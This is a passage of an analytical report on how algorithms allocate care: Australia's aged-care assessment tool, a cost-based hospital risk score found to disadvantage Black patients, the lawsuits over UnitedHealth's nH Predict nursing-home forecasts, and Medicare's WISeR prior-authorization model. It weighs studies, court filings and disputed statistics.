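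The department points out that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a national trial in 2023. But Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether they were good enough for a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not include whether the tool could replace those decisions, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

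Officials defended the tool before a Senate inquiry in 2026. Greg Pugh, who oversees home support, said that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that about 20 to 25 percent of approvals nationally were for the highest level of funding, but that the share reached 60 percent in some places. This gap is better evidence of inconsistency than anything Arkansas produced, though places with older or sicker applicants would also have had higher shares.

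Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, citing A$4 billion in unspent funds. This argument is less persuasive, because the old programme let people save unspent money for later care without limit. The balance came to about A$14,000 per person, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*.

Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not change the result. Another official replied that they decide to run the algorithm and confirm that the information in it is accurate. Assessors can therefore check the answers, but they cannot act if they believe that accurate answers have led to too little care.

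By the time of the hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for review and finished 181, changing the decision in 24 of them, or 13 percent. As in Arkansas, this rate is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong, because a reviewer who must follow the same rules can correct a wrong answer but can't change the level the tool assigns when the answers are correct.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had cleared Robodebt in 2017, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, including one to publish the rules behind automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right or count how many were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). So the investigation showed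 that the system lacked explanation and correction, but not that the tool systematically gives people too little.

There is also no proof that the government adopted the tool to save money. Officials said the government decided to use an algorithm and remove the override around the time of the 2024–25 budget. The department says that funds are limited and that standard rules are a fair way to share them. Comparing total spending by level before and after the change, for people with similar needs, would show whether the tool also reduced spending.

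If a formula allots too little care, richer people can pay for the rest themselves. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who lives on a pension of A$900 a fortnight and cannot afford the physiotherapy that the new funding no longer covers.

The Ombudsman wants a law that would let assessors replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override in June 2026. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. A Senate committee also called for an override in November, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government has offered a narrower review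 route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also offered an independent review of the algorithm, due to report in the first half of that year.

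## The hospital score that used cost to measure need

Arkansas and Australia based people's care on an assessor's answers about what each person could do. Many American hospitals instead chose patients for extra help using insurance claims for past treatment, which were easier to collect. One widely used score used those claims to forecast the next year's spending, and hospitals treated the forecast as a measure of need.

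The extra help, called high-risk care management, gives chronically ill patients specially trained nurses, additional primary care appointments and closer coordination between the people treating them. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals can offer only limited places. Ideally they would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that is hard to predict because nobody can see how the same patient would do both with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and software companies build models to find them.

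There is no single measure of health, but every insurance claim includes a price. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Cost also appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

Hospitals also had a financial reason to identify patients who were about to become expensive. They had begun signing contracts with insurers that made them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care. The aim was to "align the incentives of hospitals with the incentives of society" around lower costs, according to study materials quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

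### The 2019 study

The score was part of Impact Pro, a product of Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied it without naming it. Outsiders can rarely examine how commercial software works, but these researchers had the score's inputs, its results and the outcome it was trained to predict. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

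In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied all the primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were covered by risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The patients were 51 years old on average, and 63 percent were women. All had insurance, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

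The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, though the two groups should have been about equally sick if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

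The score was nevertheless good at predicting cost:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Emergency visits per year, all patients | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Outpatient visits per year, all patients | 4.31 | 4.94 |

Cost was a poor measure of need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on similarly sick white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same particular conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

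Counting the selected patients would not have revealed this bias. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cutoff, so the score could have appeared to favor them. Their share was larger above the cutoff because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for white patients, and it should have been even larger.

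The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how much larger the Black share of patients above the cutoff would be. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the next two candidates were equally sick. The Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No model produced this figure, although news reports often gave it as the result of fixing the score. The simulation relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be, and it never brought in sicker white patients from below the cutoff, as a better score would.

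### Two patients and one place

Two hypothetical women are candidates for the last place in a programme. The first has a flexible job and sees her specialists regularly. The second loses pay whenever she misses work, so she puts off appointments and ends up in the emergency room.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 3 | 5 |
| Planned care next year | $10,500 | $4,000 |
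| Emergency and hospital care next year | $1,500 | $5,000 |
| Total cost next year | $12,000 | $9,000 |

A perfect cost model forecasts $12,000 for the first woman and $9,000 for the second, so the first gets the place. More data or a better way of predicting cost would not change the result, because the forecasts are already correct. Ranking the women by chronic conditions, or by the cost of emergency and hospital care, would give the place to the second.

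Suppose the first woman is white and the second is Black. Deleting race from the data makes no difference, because the second woman's claims still show few appointments and low spending. The developers of the real score did exclude race. Adding race to a cost model wouldn't help either, since at best it would make the model better at predicting cost, when it should be predicting need.

Leaving out other facts can help, though. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost using data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used all 150 available facts about each patient. The other used 128 facts about current health, without past spending, age, sex or race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year,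 and it selected more Black patients.

This is surprising because extra information normally improves a prediction, and here it did improve the prediction of cost. But once a model includes people's illnesses, adding their past spending probably shows mostly who gets more treatment for the same illnesses, and so moves the ranking away from need. The researchers removed past spending and demographic facts together, so their test does not show how much each contributed. Their method is most useful to a hospital that has only cost data to train on.

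### Changing what the model predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues had better data than that. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their sample, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and tested them on the remaining third. None used race. "Avoidable" costs were those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the top 3 percent of patients as ranked by each model:

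| Outcome predicted | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. Compared with the group selected by cost, this group accounted for more of the illness and less of the total spending, but nearly as much of the avoidable spending.

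After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Cost was still part of the index, although PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* (2019) describes the new version as trained on biological rather than financial data. The excess is the number of conditions that Black patients had beyond those of white patients with equal scores. PBS says the algorithm had "missed" these conditions,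 but they had already been diagnosed.

The researchers were working unpaid with the company to build a better score for a future version of the product. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received one.

### What the doctors changed

Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", but called their conclusions misleading. In a statement reported by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (2019), it also objected to how the hospital had used the model. It said that cost was only one of many pieces of information meant for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of each patient. UnitedHealth added that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in people's care, which doctors could then address.

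Hospitals decide how to use a score, and this one had chosen to identify its top 3 percent of patients automatically. The study also tested whether doctors' judgment changed the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrollment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

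The doctors corrected little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could join the programme. They saw patients referred because of their scores, with some background on each, and had to decide whether the programme would help them. Their review was understandably weak because nobody asked them to compare these patients with sicker patients who had lower scores.

### A mistaken proxy or the buyers' real aim?

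Obermeyer sees the case as a mistake that good people could fix. He told Scientific American that it was "not a story of good and evil" and that the point was to do things better. Mullainathan told STAT News that people treat care in dollars and care in biological terms as the same thing, while algorithms apply the words literally. On this reading, the score was badly designed because it defeated the hospital's stated purpose of finding patients with complex health needs. The remedy cost little because the number of places stayed the same and only the people filling them changed.

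UnitedHealth said in its defence that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do", which supports a less innocent reading. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Vendors therefore had a reason to compete on cost forecasts, and hospitals with risk-based contracts had a reason to buy them. If the buyers wanted to control spending, the model worked as intended, and it harmed Black patients because incentives had shaped its objective.

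Obermeyer and colleagues partly agree, calling cost a reasonable choice because the programme existed at least partly to save money. But they point out that care management does not reduce spending overall. It tries to prevent emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted only to save money should therefore have looked for patients with high emergency and hospital costs, rather than patients who were expensive for any reason.

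The retrained models support this. Predicting avoidable cost captured more avoidable spending than predicting total cost, and it raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent, more than half the way to the share reached by predicting chronic conditions. Even a hospital with no interest in fairness would have had a reason to switch, so it is hard to believe that anyone chose total cost because it left out Black patients. More likely, financial contracts made cost the obvious thing to predict, and nobody checked whether it matched need or possible savings. Nonprofit hospitals and government agencies used similar models, so vendor profit cannot be the whole explanation.

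On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York State's health and financial services departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. It is unclear how their inquiry ended.

### Benjamin's objection

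Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, thought the choice of cost was only part of the problem. In *Assessing risk, automating racism* (Benjamin, 2019), a commentary published alongside the study, she wrote that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as they "are valued less". The researchers had written that something about Black patients' interactions with the health care system led them to use less care. Benjamin found this wording too passive because it hides the people and institutions that treat Black patients worse. She also rejected talk of Black patients' "lack of trust" and blamed the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness.

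She does not accuse the designers of wanting this result. She thinks racial inequality was once an explicit aim and now persists because the people who design and adopt these tools do not think carefully about systemic racism. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, had increased the pressure on hospitals to limit spending, and she also argues that a tool built to lower costs will give different results from one built to widen access.

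The $1,801 gap supports Benjamin's main point. A better score changes who gets a place in a small programme, but not how doctors treat everyone else. The hospital enrolled patients in only 1.3 percent of the yearly records in the study. Her remark that the tool might have worked similarly for everyone if institutions had valued Black people more also fits the evidence, since the score predicted cost well for both groups. None of this is a reason to keep the old proxy, and Benjamin does not suggest that it is. In a later talk, reported in CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*, she said technology can be improved but is not the ultimate solution to structural racism.

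### Race and poverty

The study compared patients by race, not by wealth, though it is often cited as evidence that algorithms harm the poor. Its patients had commercial insurance or Medicare. The researchers suggest poverty as one cause of the spending gap, because even insured people may lack transport, time off work or childcare. They also suggest direct effects of race, including discrimination and distrust. In one experiment they cite, Black patients took up more of the preventive care their doctors recommended when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

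*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance are central to racial gaps in US health spending, and warns against using cost data to allocate care without accounting for these factors. If poverty reduces spending on sick people of every race, a score based on cost will also rank poor white patients too low. This is likely, but the 2019 study did not test it.

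### Later tests of the score

The best confirmation from outside the research team is still the manufacturer's, from 2019. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from publishing patients' records, so they released artificial records with similar statistical patterns. Later studies have mostly reused these, so they offer new analyses of the same hospital rather than evidence from others.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted the commercial score into a forecast of how many chronic conditions each patient would have, then grouped patients with similar health histories. The average forecast was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third, mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for the four healthier groups.

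About half of the Black patients' records were in that sickest third, compared with a third of the white patients' records. Part of the racial gap arose because the score underestimated the illness of very sick people of both races, and Black patients were more often very sick. The rest of the gap was between similar patients. Within the sickest group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than it did white patients'.

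Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions reduced the overall racial gap from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. It also removed a gap between the sexes that nobody had been looking for. The cost model had overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, and a model trained on diagnoses will rate this person as healthy. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard. The blood tests in the original study offer some protection because they measured how severe people's illnesses were, but a patient has to reach a clinic to be tested.

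### California's replacement for cost

After the study, at least one other vendor, the consulting firm Milliman (2020), used similar measures to check its MARA risk models for racial bias. MARA already left out past costs, though the reason was to avoid giving high scores to people who had received too much treatment.

California has gone further and made the principle law for Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme. Under the California Welfare and Institutions Code, any algorithm used to assess members' risk must reduce racial and other biases by accounting for how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with other facts "beyond cost and historical utilization". The state must also report the measures its algorithm uses. Medi-Cal serves people on low incomes, so the rule covers the group that the 2019 study left out.

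The state has built a score for this purpose. According to the California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025), it predicts harmful events such as hospital admissions, and separately predicts whether people will go without care they probably need. It treats having no medical or pharmacy claims as a possible sign of unmet need, whereas a cost model would tend to rank a person with no claims near the bottom. Anyone who scores high on one kind of risk is rated high-risk overall, so low spending cannot cancel out a serious problem elsewhere.

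The health plans can assess only so many people, so the state caps the high-risk group at about 10 percent of members, which still limits how many people the score can identify. Among adults who went on to have one of the predicted problems, the score had marked only 23 percent as high-risk. The department checks this rate by race, language, sex and other traits, and wants every group to reach at least 80 percent of the statewide average. A group could therefore meet the standard with a rate of only 18.4 percent.

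The department had planned to require health plans to assess high-risk members, starting no earlier than July 2026. In August, its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) said that decisions on formally adopting the score and building it into the plans' work were "still forthcoming".

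## UnitedHealth's forecast of nursing home stays

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold the hospital cost score, also owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool forecasts how long older patients will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth. They say the insurer used these forecasts to stop paying for care that doctors had ordered.

The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare. About half of people eligible for Medicare have chosen one.

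### Why a shorter stay saves money

Each year an insurer tells Medicare how much it expects to spend per member per month, adjusted for how sick its members are. Medicare compares this bid with a benchmark for the county, as UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) explains. If Medicare approves a bid above the benchmark, members or other payers cover the difference. If the bid is below the benchmark, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits.

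The plan's income for a member does not rise during the year if she needs more care. Suppose it receives $1,000 a month for a woman who breaks her hip, and pays a nursing home $500 a day. A 25-day stay would cost $12,500, more than the plan receives for her in a year. Ending the stay after 17 days would save $4,000. The plan keeps that saving for the current year, though some of it may later reach the government and other members because bids reflect past spending. UnitedHealth gains directly because it owns both the insurer and the firm that reviews the stays. Medicare, by contrast, now pays some outside reviewers a share of the spending they prevent.

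Congress wanted private plans to control costs, and the plans have good reasons to check these stays. A nursing home that is paid by the day has an incentive to keep patients too long. Medicare covers a stay only while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, she can get only in such a facility. A patient who could do the same exercises at home doesn't qualify, even if her doctor wants her to stay. An insurer that ends a stay earlier than the doctor wanted may therefore be applying the rules correctly.

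### What nH Predict estimates and who uses it

naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the next year for $2.5 billion. The fullest public account of how it works is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed in February.

The company says nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will spend in the nursing home, how much therapy she will get there and how much she will recover. It also estimates the help she will need after she leaves and her risk of returning to hospital, and shows where similar patients went next. The plaintiffs say it compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients.

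The length of past stays is a proxy for need, much as past spending was in the hospital score. If insurers cut short some of the stays in those records, the forecasts would be too short for new patients as well. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened without the data.

naviHealth does two kinds of review. Prior authorization takes place before a patient enters the nursing home, and continued-stay review decides whether the plan will keep paying once she is there. About 460 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work on the first and 1,500 on the second. They can approve care but cannot deny it. When they cannot tell whether a case meets Medicare's rules, they pass it to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who decide.

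Coordinators use the forecast to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use it to help choose when to review her stay. UnitedHealth says its doctors do not rely on the forecast when they deny care. It adds that coordinators have not used it for prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they did before then.

### Two accounts of the same tool

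Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the insurance industry. The company admits that it did not cover the later care and that appeals were made on his behalf.

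The two sides set out their positions in the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) and in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), as well as in the February filing:

| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast for? | Fixing the day on which payment stops | Planning discharge and helping to schedule reviews |
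| Who denies care? | The model in effect, because staff must follow it | Only doctors, who apply Medicare's rules to each patient |
| Can staff depart from it? | Those who do are disciplined or dismissed | Denies this, and says coordinators use their clinical judgment |
| Who sees the forecast? | Patients and their doctors rarely do, because staff call it proprietary | It informs patients, families and nursing homes |

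Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a patient needs 25 days in a nursing home, and each review before then carries a 10 percent risk of a wrongful denial. If a short forecast leads the coordinator to schedule reviews on days 14, 18 and 22, her chance of losing coverage too early is about 27 percent. If a longer forecast leads to a single review on day 22, her chance is 10 percent. The doctors could apply the same standard in both cases without seeing the forecast, but the forecast would still affect how many people lost coverage.

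The best evidence that the forecast affected more than the timetable comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, journalists at the health news site STAT. They reported that naviHealth had set a goal of keeping nursing home stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days. Potter says this was a target for 2023 and came from the company's internal documents.

For a single 17-day stay, 1 percent is about four hours, so the goal probably applied to an average over many patients. If a coordinator had 100 patients with forecasts of 17 days each, the total would be 1,700 days and the margin 17. She could let one patient stay 17 days longer than forecast, or 17 patients one day longer. After that, she would have to offset each extra day by sending another patient home earlier than forecast. Even if she could depart from the forecast for any one patient, the goal would limit the total days for all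 of them.

In its formal answer, UnitedHealth denied in one sentence the allegations about the goal, its motive and disciplining staff. It did not say what goal, if any, its staff had. In 2023, naviHealth had described the tool as a "guide" for families and caregivers and said it was not designed to make coverage decisions (BenefitsPRO, 2023).

### Rising denials

In October 2024 the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, an investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It examined "post-acute" care, which includes nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals for patients with complex needs. Between 2019 and 2022 all three insurers refused prior authorization for this care far more often than for other kinds, according to the American Hospital Association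 (2024).

Axios (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose every year while the company was automating its reviews. A federal magistrate judge later wrote that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

This timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show that the forecast caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare gained naviHealth's staff, doctors and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have led to more denials. The pandemic began a few months later and changed which patients went to nursing homes. The figures also concern prior authorization, whereas most of naviHealth's coordinators work on continued stays, and patients like Lokken lost coverage after admission. Some of the care counted was in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use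 nH Predict.

The lawsuits name UnitedHealth and Humana as users of nH Predict, but not CVS. If CVS did not use it, the tool cannot be the only reason that insurers refuse so much of this care. Researchers could better test the tool's effect by following similar patients in several plans that hired naviHealth at different times and checking whether denials rose each time.

A higher denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The subcommittee accused the insurers of "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits" by targeting expensive stays. It has strong evidence that the insurers concentrated on these stays, but any insurer trying to control costs would probably look for savings there first. To show that the insurers intended to refuse necessary care, the subcommittee would need evidence that they knew the denials were wrong or didn't care whether they were.

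The problem seems to have continued. In July 2026 a senator from each party wrote to the three insurers after federal inspectors found that barriers to post-acute care had persisted and sometimes worsened, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. Its members lose income when insurers refuse a stay.

### The "90 percent error rate"

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it is wrong 90 percent of the time. The plaintiffs base this on their allegation that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90 percent of the time. They make that allegation, which UnitedHealth denies, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but do not know first-hand.

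The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. That number comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, most of whose members are too young for Medicare. Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12 percent of prior authorization denials in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, according to Potter.

Here is what each pair of figures would mean for 100,000 denials, assuming that a reversal always marks an error and a failed appeal never does:

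| | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | 9,600 |
| Upheld | 20 | 2,400 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,000 |
| Error rate if every unappealed denial was right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Error rate if every unappealed denial was wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The plaintiffs' figures are consistent with almost any error rate. The newer figures raise the minimum to nearly one denial in ten but still leave a very wide range. They also cover every kind of treatment that needs prior authorization, so the rate for nursing home stays could be higher or lower.

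As in Michigan, the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal without a relative's help.

The table assumes that appeal outcomes show whether denials were correct, which is doubtful. A patient may win because her doctor sends records the insurer had never seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence then available. An appeal can also fail when the denial was wrong. Lokken's denial apparently stood, so it would count as correct in a reversal rate, though his family disputes that it was.

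Repeated denials make the figure even harder to interpret. The plaintiffs allege that as soon as a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth asks for new medical records and starts the process again. UnitedHealth denies this too. If it did happen, a patient could win three appeals, lose the fourth and be left without coverage, even though 75 percent of her denials had been reversed.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict. That would require comparing the days it forecast with the days each patient needed, including patients whose care the insurer approved. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate for denials by reviewing a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed. If they judged 120 of 400 denials to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 25 and 35 percent.

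The appeal figures are more useful as evidence about the insurer's incentives. If patients appeal 12 percent of denials and win 80 percent of those appeals, the insurer still avoids paying about 90 of every 100 claims it denies. It would therefore have little financial reason to prevent wrongful denials.

### What the lawsuit can decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The other two concern UnitedHealth's promise in the insurance contract that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs must show that UnitedHealth broke this promise by using nH Predict instead.

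The case concerns whether UnitedHealth's doctors made the decisions on their own. Tunheim will not decide whether the patients should have had more care, so the plaintiffs could win even if every denial was medically correct, or lose even if the doctors made many bad decisions.

The two sides then fought over documents. UnitedHealth argued that its ordinary pursuit of profit could not prove bad faith, and that the plaintiffs were on a fishing expedition. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled mostly for the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) divides the material as follows:

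| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool's goals and expected benefits, whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who they were | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with post-acute claims, and any savings it projected on those claims | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
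| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | The disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into its use of nH Predict or AI on post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Care reviews | Nursing home policies and training since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals |

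Elkins wanted the older documents because a change in staff training or incentives after 2019 could be indirect evidence that the company had broken its contracts. She also ordered the company to hand over its internal AI board's reviews of nH Predict and identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients.

She based her refusals on the narrow claims that remained. She was not persuaded that the source code and data mattered to a dispute over who made the decisions, or that group-wide profits would help calculate damages. The plaintiffs would have needed a much stronger justification for opening every employee's disciplinary file. She excluded the other hospitals because the company had provided sworn evidence that it did not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it.

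These documents could settle much of the argument about motive. A plan to cut a set number of nursing home days, with bonuses for meeting it, would be strong evidence that money shaped how naviHealth used the forecast. Papers that projected savings only from smoother discharges and fewer returns to hospital would support the company. But without the data and code, the plaintiffs will struggle to test whether the predicted stays are too short, or shorter for some groups than for others.

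A judge gave UnitedHealth an extra month, until 29 April, to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The company got another short extension in May. By 10 August, nobody had testified in a deposition.

In the latest ruling, a procedural one on 1 September, Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts cannot second-guess rates a regulator has approved (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members, unless that date has moved, and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

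### The Humana and Cigna suits

Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar class action in Kentucky. In the *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), five Humana members allege that the company used nH Predict "in place of real doctors" to refuse care to elderly patients.

The California case against Cigna concerns a different system, called PxDx. The plaintiffs say it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor signed each denial but could not have read the patient's file. That dispute is about how much time human reviewers spent, while the nH Predict cases are about what influenced them. Review time could matter for UnitedHealth too, and comparing the number of denials with the hours its 122 doctors worked would show whether they had time for the individual reviews the company describes.

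Cigna and Humana were both still fighting these suits in late September 2026, according to Potter.

### Were the patients poor?

Medicare covers older people of all incomes, and the plaintiffs do not claim that UnitedHealth singled out poor ones. Some plaintiffs clearly had money. One is suing as the trustee of a family trust, and another of the original plaintiffs spent more than $70,000 on care, according to BenefitsPRO. The disputed denial rates are compared by year, insurer and type of care, but not by patients' income.

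People who paid for their own care may also be more likely to sue, because they have bills to recover. A patient who could not afford another night in the nursing home would have gone home, or relied on Medicaid if she qualified. She might then fall or recover more slowly, and that harm is harder to prove and to value in dollars. Equal denial rates could therefore hurt poor patients more, though large bills could also make some of the patients who pay for their own care poor. Comparing denial rates for equally ill members with and without Medicaid would show whether poor patients also lose coverage more often.

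One of the plaintiffs' ways of calculating damages could also favour better-off members. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the promised reviews. But many members pay UnitedHealth no premium, and they might recover little or nothing under this theory. People with little money have good reason to choose such plans. However, the plaintiffs are also seeking compensation for the broken contracts themselves.

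## Medicare reviewers paid a share of the spending they avert

The patients suing UnitedHealth need internal documents to show whether savings influenced its use of nH Predict. In a newer Medicare programme, the link between denials and money is public, because the government pays reviewers a share of the spending they avert.

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to original Medicare, which the government runs itself, and affects an estimated 6.4 million people, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. Original Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In 2023, less than 1 percent of its spending on doctors' services, outpatient care and supplies required such prior authorization,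 according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose more than a dozen kinds of treatment that it considers prone to waste or fraud. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain. Others include implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency care is exempt.

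A different technology company reviews the requests in each state. Zyter reviews them in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio and Virtix in Washington. BHM's *Industry Watch Alert* lists Humata for Oklahoma and Cohere for Texas.

### From request to appeal

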